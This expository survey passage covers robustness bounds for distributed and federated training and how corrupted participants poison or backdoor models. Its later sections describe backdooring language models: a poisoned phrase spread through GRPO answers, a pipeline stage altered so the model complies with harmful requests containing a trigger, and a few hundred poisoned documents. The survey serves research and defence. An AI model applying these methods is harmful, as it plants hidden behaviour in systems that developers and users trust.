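Allouah and colleagues proved that κ can't be less than f/(n − 2f). To see why, suppose f is 30 and, of 100 workers, 70 send 0 and 30 send 1. If the 70 are the honest workers, their variance is zero, so the rule must output exactly 0. But the corrupted workers may instead be 30 of those that sent 0. The rule receives the same values, so it still outputs 0, but the honest workers now sent 40 zeros and 30 ones, with a mean of 3/7 and a variance of 12/49. The squared error is 9/49, which is 0.75 times the variance, so κ must be at least 0.75, which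 equals f/(n − 2f) = 30/40.

The table gives this minimum for 100 workers.

| Corrupted workers | Smallest possible κ | Worst error, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | at least 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.75 | at least 0.87 |
| 45 | 4.5 | at least 2.1 |
| 49 | 24.5 | at least 4.9 |

Between 30 and 49 corrupted workers, the unavoidable error grows almost sixfold, though the formal breakdown point is still ahead.

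Common rules can do worse than this minimum even with one corrupted worker. Suppose 50 honest workers send −1 and 50 send 1. A single corrupted worker can then set the median to any number from −1 to 1 by sending that number. Under the trimmed mean with f = 1, the same worker moves the result by at most about 0.01. Allouah and colleagues proved that κ is at least 1/3 for Krum and both medians whenever f is at least 1, while the trimmed mean's κ shrinks roughly in proportion to f/n.

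Practitioners often preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but it had no such guarantee until 2026, when *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues) gave the first proof that it is robust. The paper also points out that some values of κ that earlier papers called tight are not, and it defines a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works. It uses a slight variant of Krum that counts one more neighbour and so works up to f = 49 with 100 workers. At that size, with MultiKrum averaging n − f vectors, its bounds place the coefficient in the following ranges:

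| Corrupted workers | Krum | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 30 | 2.3 to 10.2 | 3.0 to 7.8 |
| 45 | 8.2 to 32.1 | 4.5 to 32.1 |
| 49 | 24.5 to 148.6 | 24.5 to 148.6 |

The ranges overlap in every row, so the bounds don't prove that MultiKrum's worst case is better than Krum's. The evidence for that still comes from experiments. The bounds do show that when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted, this version of MultiKrum has a coefficient at least four times the universal minimum, so it falls short of the best possible rule.

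### Why a bounded error still leaves room to steer

Even with a limit on the error in each round, training can produce a range of models. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the honest workers' average gradient is θ − 20, so honest training would end at 20. If their gradients have a standard deviation of 2 and κ is 0.75, the corrupted workers can shift the combined gradient by at most √0.75 × 2, or about 1.7. The parameter stops moving where the honest gradient cancels this shift. By pushing steadily in one direction, the adversary might therefore make training settle as low as 18.3 or as high as 21.7, but no further from 20.

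By the same reasoning, an adversary can hold a model with many parameters only at points where the honest gradient is at most √κ standard deviations long. Allouah and colleagues proved a guarantee of the same form for a whole training run. After T rounds, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where G² bounds the variance of the honest gradients. A large neural network may have many parameter settings that satisfy this condition, and they may behave differently on some inputs.

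El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) that having many parameters also makes it easier to hide a bias. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the honest values for each have a standard deviation of 0.001. These small differences add up, so two honest gradients are typically about 1.41 apart. If the corrupted workers send the honest mean with a single entry changed by 0.9, their vector is about 1.35 from a typical honest gradient, closer than the honest gradients are to each other. Krum would probably select it, although the changed entry is 900 standard deviations from its normal value.

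El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a two-stage rule, Bulyan, to prevent this. It runs Krum repeatedly to select roughly n − 2f vectors, then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to the median. This removes the single extreme entry, but Bulyan tolerates fewer corrupted workers. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives its requirement as n ≥ 4f + 3, which allows at most 24 corrupted workers out of 100.

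Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an adversary can get around Bulyan by making a small change to every parameter instead of a large change to one. Suppose the corrupted workers all send the honest mean with every entry shifted by z standard deviations. The squared distance between this vector and a typical honest gradient is proportional to 1 + z², compared with 2 for two honest gradients. So if z is below 1, the corrupted vector again looks more typical than the honest ones. Checking each parameter separately doesn't help, because for any one parameter many honest values are further from the mean.

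Corrupted workers can use a larger z to control a median. Baruch and colleagues consider 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted. If two honest values lie beyond the corrupted one, those two workers and the corrupted workers make up a majority, so the median is at least as far from the honest mean as the corrupted value. They calculate that z can be 1.75, but this seems too high because only about 4% of honest values lie that far out on one side, or about one of the 26 honest workers. A z of about 1.43 would leave two beyond it on average. Both values are well within the range of honest variation.

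The shift matters because it points the same way in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, random noise adds up to only about 32 standard deviations because most of it cancels. A constant shift of half a standard deviation adds up to 500, unless the honest gradients counteract it.

In their experiments, corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, or to plant backdoors without hurting accuracy. Because all the workers drew on similar data, the adversary could estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients from the corrupted workers' data, without seeing the honest gradients themselves.

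### Momentum makes a steady bias visible

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi responded to such attacks by using information from earlier rounds. A server that treats each round separately can't distinguish a worker slightly off in a random direction from one always off in the same direction. The paper proves that any method that ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds must have an error of about (f/n)σ², where σ² is the variance caused by random batches.

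Their remedy is for each worker to send its momentum, a running average of its gradients. In each round, a worker computes a new gradient g and replaces its momentum m with βm + (1 − β)g, where β is between 0 and 1. The server then applies a robust rule to the momenta.

As long as the true gradient changes slowly, averaging with β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation of the random part to about 23% of its original value and leaves a constant bias unchanged. A shift of one standard deviation in the gradients therefore becomes a shift of about 4.4 standard deviations in the momenta, which a robust rule can detect. To stay hidden, the adversary has to make its shift less than a quarter as large.

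Momentum limits an adversary's steady push but doesn't prevent it, and it removes only the gradient variation that averages out over time. Honest workers with different data will have different gradients in every round, and an adversary can hide within those differences.

### When honest workers hold different data

Suppose 110 hospitals train a diagnostic model together. Ten are corrupted, and only ten of the 100 honest ones have patients with a certain rare disease. For a parameter that matters only for this disease, the other 90 honest hospitals send gradients close to zero. If the corrupted hospitals contradict the ten with relevant data, the server receives ten gradients on each side, although the adversary controls only an eleventh of the hospitals.

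Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe the differences between honest workers with two numbers, G and B, that satisfy

(average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² over the honest workers) ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

for every setting of the parameters. Here gᵢ is the gradient on worker i's data and g is the average of the honest gradients. G limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and B limits how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. Earlier work had usually set B to 0, which rules out even simple problems. For example, if one of two workers has the gradient θ and the other always has 0, the average is θ/2 and each worker differs from it by θ/2. No fixed G² covers this for every θ, but B = 1 does.

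If G is above 0, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the corrupted fraction reaches

1/(2 + B²)

The proof uses the same kind of conflict as the hospital example. One group of f workers has data that favour one value of a parameter, another group of f has data that favour a different value, and the remaining workers' data hardly depend on it. Either group could be the corrupted one, and the two values can be arbitrarily far apart.

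Suppose a share p of the honest workers are informed, meaning that their gradients depend on the parameter in the same way, and the other honest workers send 0. Then B² is (1 − p)/p, and the breakdown point is p/(1 + p), where there are as many corrupted workers as informed ones.

| Share of honest workers with relevant data | B² | Breakdown point | Corrupted workers tolerated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
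| All | 0 | 1/2 | 49 |
| One half | 1 | 1/3 | 33 |
| One third | 2 | 1/4 | 24 |
| One tenth | 9 | 1/11 | 9 |
| One hundredth | 99 | 1/101 | 0 |

The last column gives the most that any algorithm could tolerate. A particular rule may fail below that limit, or in a different way. In the hospital example, the coordinate-wise median is close to zero whatever the ten corrupted hospitals send, so they can't steer that parameter, but the model also never learns about the disease.

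Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues tested several robust rules on handwritten digits, with ten honest workers that each had images of only one digit. The corrupted workers reversed the direction of their gradients. All the rules failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupted.

The rules in that test already included nearest neighbour mixing, an improvement from *Fixing by Mixing*. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself. This reduces the differences between honest workers' vectors. In that paper's tests, four of 17 workers were corrupted and the data were very unevenly distributed. The table gives the best accuracy each rule reached during training, under whichever of five attacks hurt it most. Without corrupted workers, ordinary averaging reached 98%.

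| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten digits. The attacks aimed to ruin the model, not to steer it.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out how much error remains after long training when random batches and differing data are both present. They measure the error by the squared length of the honest gradient. Ignoring constant factors, it levels off at

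- κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) without momentum
- κG²/(1 − κB²) with momentum

So momentum removes the error due to random batches but not the error due to differing data. A larger B makes a given rule less effective by shrinking the denominator. If κ is 0.75, raising B from 0 to 1 quadruples the remaining error, and the guarantee no longer holds once κB² reaches 1.

Ruan and colleagues also proved that these limits can't be improved using κ alone, by constructing a rule and a training problem for which the error is this large. In every round, the constructed rule makes the largest error its κ allows, always in a harmful direction, so a real rule with the same κ could do better. In their experiments with four corrupted workers out of 17, momentum helped under every attack, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*, but the models were still worse than those trained by the honest workers alone.

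### Workers that can send anything and workers that can only choose data

Some corrupted workers can only poison their data, choosing their training examples before the run starts and then computing gradients honestly. Earlier theory had found that these workers could damage the training loss about as much as Byzantine workers could. But in repeated experiments, Byzantine workers did more harm to performance on new data.

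Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) explained the difference in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*. They studied uniform stability, which measures how much a model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys in which training can get stuck, corrupted workers add the following amounts to this sensitivity, up to factors that don't depend on f or n:

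- f/(n − f) if they can only poison their data
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) if they are Byzantine and make up at least a third of the group

With 49 corrupted workers out of 100, the amount is about 0.96 for poisoning and 4.9 for Byzantine workers. The poisoning amount stays below 1 however close f comes to half, while the Byzantine amount keeps growing with the size of the group. Boudou and colleagues proved these results for a rule that averages the n − f gradients that agree best with each other.

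The proof includes a case in which a third of the workers steer this rule. Suppose five honest workers send 1 and five send −1, so the honest mean is 0, while five corrupted workers send 2. The rule averages the ten values with the smallest variance. The honest values have a variance of 1, but the five 1s and five 2s have a variance of only 0.25. The rule therefore discards every honest worker that sent −1 and outputs 1.5. By sending other values between 0 and 3, the corrupted workers can choose any result between 0.5 and 2.

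Byzantine workers can also react to what they observe. In the proof, they watch the honest gradients and reverse their push when they detect that one training example has changed, which sends the model in the opposite direction. Workers that fixed their data in advance can't react this way, and they can't send a gradient larger than real data could produce.

These are worst cases built from very simple losses. It is still an open question whether the gap also grows this way when fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted. In a numerical test with 15 workers, Boudou and colleagues found that Byzantine workers did more harm for every number of corrupted workers from one to seven.

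One proposed defense would require workers to supply zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the server check that a gradient comes from data the worker committed to earlier, without seeing the data. Byzantine workers could then attack only by poisoning their data, since the proofs would not stop them from committing to harmful data.

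## Federated learning: planting a chosen behaviour with few participants

In a training cluster, every worker sends a gradient in every round. That is impractical for a company that wants to train a model on a billion phones, so it uses federated learning. In each round, a server picks a small random sample of devices, called clients. Each sampled client trains the current model on its own data, which never leave the phone, and sends back the change in the parameters, called an update. The server then adds the average update to the model. Google trains the next-word suggestions of its Gboard keyboard this way. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues noted in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that deployed systems combine updates by plain averaging.

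Sampling helps an adversary who needs only one corrupted device in a round much more than one who needs a corrupted majority to control a median. Suppose 1% of 10,000 devices are corrupted and the server samples 100 per round. The sample contains at least one corrupted device in 63.6% of rounds, but a corrupted majority would occur less than once in 10⁷⁰ rounds.

In a large population, the chance that a round includes a corrupted device depends on what fraction of devices are corrupted and how many are sampled, and hardly at all on the total number of devices.

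| Corrupted fraction | 100 clients per round | 1,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

### Why a backdoor meets little resistance

When an adversary tries to ruin a model, honest clients' updates keep repairing the damaged predictions. A backdoor concerns inputs that honest clients seldom or never have, so their updates have little effect on it, much as the 90 hospitals without relevant patients sent gradients close to zero. Large neural networks also have enough capacity to learn an extra behaviour without getting worse at their main task, so the server's ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

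Attacks designed for federated averaging therefore achieve far more than the general theorem on poisoning by many parties guarantees.

### Replacing the model in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single client can plant a backdoor in a single round. Let G be the current model, and suppose the server adds up the updates and divides the total by s:

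new model = G + (sum of updates)/s

The adversary trains its own model X, which does the main task well and also has the backdoor. It then submits the update s(X − G). Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel out, so the new model is close to X.

For example, suppose one parameter is 4, the adversary wants 4.3, and s is 100. The adversary submits 100 × 0.3 = 30. If the honest updates to that parameter add up to 2, the new value is 4 + 32/100 = 4.32. The corrupted worker that sent (−23, 21) in the training cluster used the same trick, but it had to know the sum of the honest gradients, while the adversary here can treat the sum of the honest updates as zero.

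Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement and tried it on two tasks:

- **Image recognition.** The server sampled 10 of 100 clients per round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall.
- **Word prediction.** The server sampled 100 of 83,293 clients per round, each with the posts of one Reddit user. The backdoor made the model complete a phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

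In both tasks, a single corrupted client that was selected only once immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The success rate then declined as honest clients kept training.

An adversary with more clients gets selected more often and can renew the backdoor. In the word task, controlling 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. On average, eight clients would be selected about once in that time. An adversary who only poisoned its clients' data needed far more clients for a similar effect, though the paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results. In the image task, controlling 1% of the clients (a single one) worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

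How long a backdoor lasts depends on how often honest clients update the same parameters. Most of the word model's parameters describe individual words, and a client updates only those for words in its own data. A backdoor with a rare trigger phrase therefore survives longer than one with a common phrase. Backdoors also tended to stay if they were planted when the model had nearly converged, while those planted early in training soon disappeared.

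Krum makes the attack easier because it uses a single client's model as the new global model. The adversary only has to submit a backdoored model close to the current one, with no scaling. A median blocks model replacement, but it also discards unusual updates from honest clients. Without any attack, using a median cut the word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also argued that the server couldn't filter updates without giving up privacy. Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, because a single update can reveal a lot about its sender's data. This is less of an obstacle now that *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) has introduced a protocol that finds an approximate median without exposing anyone's value. Small committees of participants jointly count how many values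 lie below a trial number, then raise or lower the trial number and count again. The protocol needs no server and withstands corruption of just under a quarter of the participants. The tests involved up to a million participants.

### Limiting the size of updates

Model replacement needs a very large update, so the obvious defence is to shrink any update above a size limit. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The adversary wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, which was not the case in the earlier experiments.

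Without a limit, the attack's success depended heavily on the fraction of clients that were corrupted. Sun and colleagues compared 3.3%, an average of one corrupted client per round, with 0.33%, an average of one every ten rounds. They concluded that the attack weakens below 1%.

Most honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting each update's length to 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even with a corrupted client in every round. With 30 clients of equal weight, this limit lets each client move the average by at most 0.1. A limit of 5 wasn't enough by itself, but adding a little random noise to the model's parameters weakened the backdoor further.

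Sun and colleagues gave their success rates only as graphs. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment and reported numbers. The backdoor succeeded about 88% of the time after 300 rounds without a defence, and 16% of the time with a limit of 5 plus noise. The defence did worse on other tasks. With a limit of 10, three backdoors in a Reddit word model still worked 60% to 70% of the time.

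A limit also changes how sampling affects the attack. If the server samples ten times as many clients, it selects a corrupted one more often, but each limited update has a tenth of the weight, so the adversary's average push per round stays the same. To succeed, the adversary has to push in the same direction over many rounds without honest clients undoing its work in between.

### Choosing inputs that honest clients don't have

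Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded by choosing backdoors that honest clients would rarely undo. They collected inputs that the model would normally handle correctly but that are very rare in the training data. One backdoor was meant to make the model label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and another to make it read 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s.

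The adversary also kept its updates within the limit from the start by moving its model back to within a fixed distance of the server's model after every few training steps. With suitable tuning, this version got past all five defences tested, including size limits, added noise, Krum and MultiKrum. A simpler version that only poisoned data got past the size limit but usually failed against Krum. Wang and colleagues report that corrupting 0.5% to 1% of the clients was enough across their five tasks.

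There is a mathematical reason to doubt that size limits can exclude every backdoor. Suppose an attacker could fool a model by altering each of k inputs by at most ε. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, changing the weights of a single layer by at most

ε√k/ρ

produces the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs, while leaving the answers on the other data as they were. Here ρ is larger when the layer responds to different inputs in clearly different ways. So if tiny changes to its inputs can fool a model, a small change to its weights may be enough to plant a backdoor.

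The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the rare inputs with correct labels, but it still worked fairly well when they held half of those inputs. Defences that reject unusual updates stop these honest clients from weakening the attack. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, the Krum defence never selected any of those clients.

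### How many devices could an adversary corrupt?

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that researchers had been studying adversaries nobody is likely to face. Earlier work on ruining federated models typically assumed that 20% to 50% of the clients were corrupted. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would be 250 million phones. They argue for much lower ceilings:

- 0.1% of devices for an adversary who only poisons data
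- 0.01% for an adversary who breaks into devices and alters their updates

The second kind of adversary must control each phone's software, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. It could buy phones at about $25 each. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million before other costs. A government could afford that much more easily than a prankster, so the ceiling depends on who the adversary is. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the company can keep out fake accounts, which would be far cheaper than phones.

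At these fractions, even plain averaging held up fairly well in the paper's tests. An image classifier's best accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% altered their updates. On a handwriting task, the paper gives two figures for the loss from altered updates: ten percentage points in the introduction and about two in the results. With a limit on the size of updates, the loss was mostly below one point, even with 1% of clients corrupted.

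These results concern attempts to ruin the model and provide little evidence about steering it. A backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so a defence that preserves accuracy may not have stopped one. The measure is also lenient because it uses the highest accuracy the model reached during training. A model that the adversary ruined in the last round would count as unharmed.

Still, the proposed ceilings are a useful check on the backdoor experiments. The word-prediction attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues uses 0.01% of the clients, which just meets the stricter ceiling, but it relies on the huge updates that a size limit is meant to stop. The attack with rare inputs gets past size limits, but it uses 0.5% of the clients, which is 50 times the ceiling for altered updates and five times the ceiling for poisoned data.

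Wang and colleagues found that an adversary who took part in as few as one round in a hundred could still plant its backdoor gradually if training went on long enough. An adversary with 0.01% of the devices would take part about that often if the server sampled 100 clients per round. But most of the study's tasks used only ten clients per round, which gives each corrupted update ten times as much weight, so it is unclear whether the attack would work at 0.01% in a large deployment.

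*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practice. It does treat malicious clients that submit backdoored updates over several rounds as a realistic threat, because they need no special access to the training process.

Federated learning among hospitals or banks involves at most about a hundred clients, and all of them take part in every round. One corrupted client is therefore at least about 1% of the group and never has to wait to be selected. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely here because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software, but their experiments don't test this judgement about incentives and security.

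### When only a few clients turn up

The calculation that makes a corrupted majority unlikely assumes a large sample of clients. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) studies systems in which clients come and go, such as networks that rely on satellites. In its example, 30 of 200 clients (15%) are corrupted, and each client has a 2% chance of taking part in a round, so an average round has only four participants. In 21% of rounds, at least 33% of the participants are corrupted. If rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in ten is about 90%.

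Many of these rounds have three or fewer participants, so a single corrupted client is enough to reach the threshold. Controlling a median takes half the participants, and by the same formula an adversary with 15% of the clients has that many in about 10% of rounds. An adversary who can choose when to take part could do better by using its clients only in rounds with few participants.

Maric and Abbas simulated clients that reversed the direction of their updates while the server used a median. The parameter error fell below 0.001 with 30% participation but stayed near 0.01 with 3%. Skipping rounds with fewer than eight participants removed sudden errors but slowed training. Saving updates until there were eight avoided most of the delay.

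### Guaranteeing a prediction by voting

Even a robust aggregation rule doesn't guarantee that the model will still give the right answer for a particular input. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) provides such a guarantee by training many models on different groups of clients and combining their predictions on each input by vote.

Suppose there are n clients, m of them corrupted, and each model learns from a random group of k. The share of possible groups with no corrupted member is

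c = C(n − m, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. In the worst case, every model from a contaminated group switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The leader's share of the vote falls by 1 − c and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the original lead is greater than 2(1 − c).

With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, 20 corrupted clients contaminate about 18% of the groups, so any label that leads by more than 37 percentage points is safe. With 66 corrupted clients, only an almost unanimous vote is safe, and with 67, no vote is safe. Cao and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

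Training a model for every possible group of clients would take far too long, so the method used 500 models and allowed for sampling error. On handwritten digits, it guaranteed at least 88% accuracy no matter what 20 corrupted clients out of 1,000 did. With 61 corrupted clients, it could no longer guarantee any accuracy. Ordinary federated averaging can't guarantee any accuracy if even one client is corrupted.

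Each client in this scheme belongs to about 1% of the groups. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also tested groups that don't overlap, which reduces the damage one client can do. The server assigns each client to a single group using its user ID, which the client can't change after registering. A corrupted client can then spoil only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the leader to the runner-up. A prediction can withstand corrupted clients up to half the leader's margin, rounded down, or slightly fewer if the runner-up would win a tie.

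For example, suppose 440 of 500 models classify a digit as 7 and 40 classify it as 1, a margin of 400. With 200 corrupted clients, the two labels could tie, and FLCert would choose 1 because it breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered label. The prediction is therefore safe against up to 199 corrupted clients. With 1,000 clients divided among 500 groups, FLCert guaranteed 81% accuracy despite 100 corrupted clients.

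For each input, an adversary needs at least the guaranteed number of clients to change the answer, whatever attack it uses, including a backdoor. This number is high only where the honest models mostly agree. The models may well disagree on the rare inputs that Wang and colleagues exploited, and that would leave little or no guarantee. Small groups also produce weaker models. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on an image task with 1,000 clients, a certified ensemble was 74.2% accurate without any attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

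## Language models trained by independent contributors: completions, model stages and documents

In federated learning, every client trains a full copy of the model and returns an update, which a server can compare with the others. A large language model may be too big to fit on a contributor's computer or to send back and forth over a home internet connection, so projects that train such models on strangers' machines often divide the work in other ways. Some contributors send answers that the model has written, and everyone trains on them. Others hold a few of the model's layers and pass on intermediate results. Many more people contribute without joining a project, by publishing documents that developers later collect as training data. In these cases there may be no set of gradients to compare, so the robust rules that protect a training cluster may not apply.

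### One score for a whole answer

Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a widely used version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

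where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every word in an answer with a negative one. Separate machines can share the work of writing answers cheaply, because they need to exchange only text.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed how a corrupted contributor can exploit this. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check the rest of the text, so a corrupted agent can send a correct solution with an unrelated phrase in it. Since one advantage applies to the whole completion, training reinforces the phrase along with the solution.

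Suppose a group has 12 answers. A corrupted agent wrote three of them, all correct and all containing the phrase. Honest agents wrote the other nine and got three right. Six answers earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, so μ and σ are both 0.5. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1, and each wrong one −1. The corrupted agent wrote a quarter of the answers but half of the rewarded ones, and training discourages only the six wrong answers, none of which contains the phrase.

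The table shows how this changes as the honest agents improve.

| Correct answers among the nine honest ones | Corrupted agent's share of correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.73 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 27% | 0.30 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |

The adversary has the most power early in training, when honest models often answer incorrectly. Once every answer in a group is correct, training on that group no longer changes the models, but by then they may have already learned to produce the phrase, and nothing in the reward would remove it.

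### One corrupted node in four

Blagoev and colleagues trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 rounds, one on each of four nodes. An adversary controlled one node. Each round used 32 questions with 12 answers each. In the "horizontal" arrangement, all four nodes answered the same questions and wrote three answers to each. In the "vertical" arrangement, each node chose its own questions and wrote all 12 answers to them.

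| Behaviour the adversary wanted | Arrangement | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Put the phrase "Hail to the Thief" in the reasoning | Horizontal | Almost 100% of answers within 40 rounds |
| Treat 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | Vertical | About 90% |
| Use the adversary's code library in programs | Horizontal | Over 50% |
| Write needlessly long answers | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

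The code attack did worst, partly because many problems didn't need the four arithmetic functions in the adversary's library. Most of the attacks took longer to work on a model twice the size, which is consistent with the table of advantages, since the larger model starts out better at the task. Keeping the correct answers secret from the nodes didn't help, because the corrupted node generated several solutions and took the most common result as correct.

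These are clear cases of steering, but the behaviours had no trigger, so they appeared in ordinary use. A developer who read a few answers would notice the phrase but might miss the extra library.

Blagoev and colleagues corrupted one node in four in most of their experiments, but this share is not a threshold. They argue that only the share of answers from corrupted nodes matters, not the number of nodes. If all honest answers are wrong and a share p of the group is poisoned, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined push, √(p(1 − p)). This is greatest when p is one half, but at one fifth it is still 80% of the maximum.

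A smaller corrupted fraction can steer the model when contributors choose their own questions. In that arrangement, the arithmetic attack lost little of its success as the corrupted share fell, whereas the phrase attack failed at very low shares when all nodes answered the same questions. An adversary that chooses its questions writes the whole group of answers, so it can pick questions that involve 2 + 2. It can also get half of its answers wrong on purpose, which gives the other, poisoned half a high advantage.

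### Two ways to screen answers

Discarding answers with unusual rewards would not work here, because poisoned answers earn the same reward as any other correct answer. It would also remove the rare correct answers early in training, when they are most useful for training an honest model. Blagoev and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but this gave minimal protection.

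One defence they tested makes each honest node run incoming answers through its own copy of the model. The node rejects an answer if any token (a word or part of a word) is not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This check stopped the phrase and the code library. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". The long answers also got through, which the adversary had obtained from the model itself by generating 80 answers and keeping the longest good one. The check requires all nodes to hold the same model. Nodes could apply a stricter check by reproducing each answer exactly, if everyone knew the random seed behind it and their hardware gave identical results. The adversary would also have to be unable to choose the seed, because otherwise it could keep trying seeds until it got an answer it liked.

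The other defence uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters as a judge, and any answer it classifies as malicious or wrong gets no reward. The judge stopped the phrase and the code library but not the long answers. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it.

In a separate test, the judge accepted under 4% of the poisoned answers but also rejected about a quarter of the good honest solutions. When it had to decide without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 86% of the answers containing the phrase. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of them, often without mentioning the phrase. When the model in training served as its own judge, it learned to accept everything.

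The adversary in these tests did not try to evade either defence. Blagoev and colleagues point out that an adversary might add text designed to manipulate the judge.

### Holding one stage of the model

A language model's layers process text in order, so a project can use pipeline parallelism, which splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each stage to a different machine. If only one machine holds a stage, the others have no second result to compare with its output.

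In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested what one such participant can do. They split a one-billion-parameter model into four stages and gave the adversary control of only the second. The adversary saw neither the prompts nor the model's answers as text. While the group trained the model on conversations about finance, the adversary altered its stage so that the finished model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger word.

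The model complied with 94% of these requests, compared with about 20% of harmful requests after the same training without an attack. Its performance on the finance data hardly changed, so ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the problem. After a further round of safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests.

The adversary had to know the starting model and which layers it held. The starting model is hard to keep secret in an open project, and an adversary who didn't know its layers could prepare for each possible stage in advance. But Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, with no defences. One participant in four is also a misleading threshold, because the attack depended on sole control of a stage. A longer pipeline with one machine per stage might be just as exposed to one corrupted participant in forty.

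Larger projects give each stage to several workers. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a way to detect corrupted workers, assuming they make up less than half of every stage. With seven stages of ten workers each, five corrupted workers in the same stage would break this assumption, even though they are only about 7% of all workers.

### A few hundred documents

People who publish text online may contribute to a language model without any access to its training. Researchers usually assumed that an adversary would need to control a fixed fraction of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

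Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models grow. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

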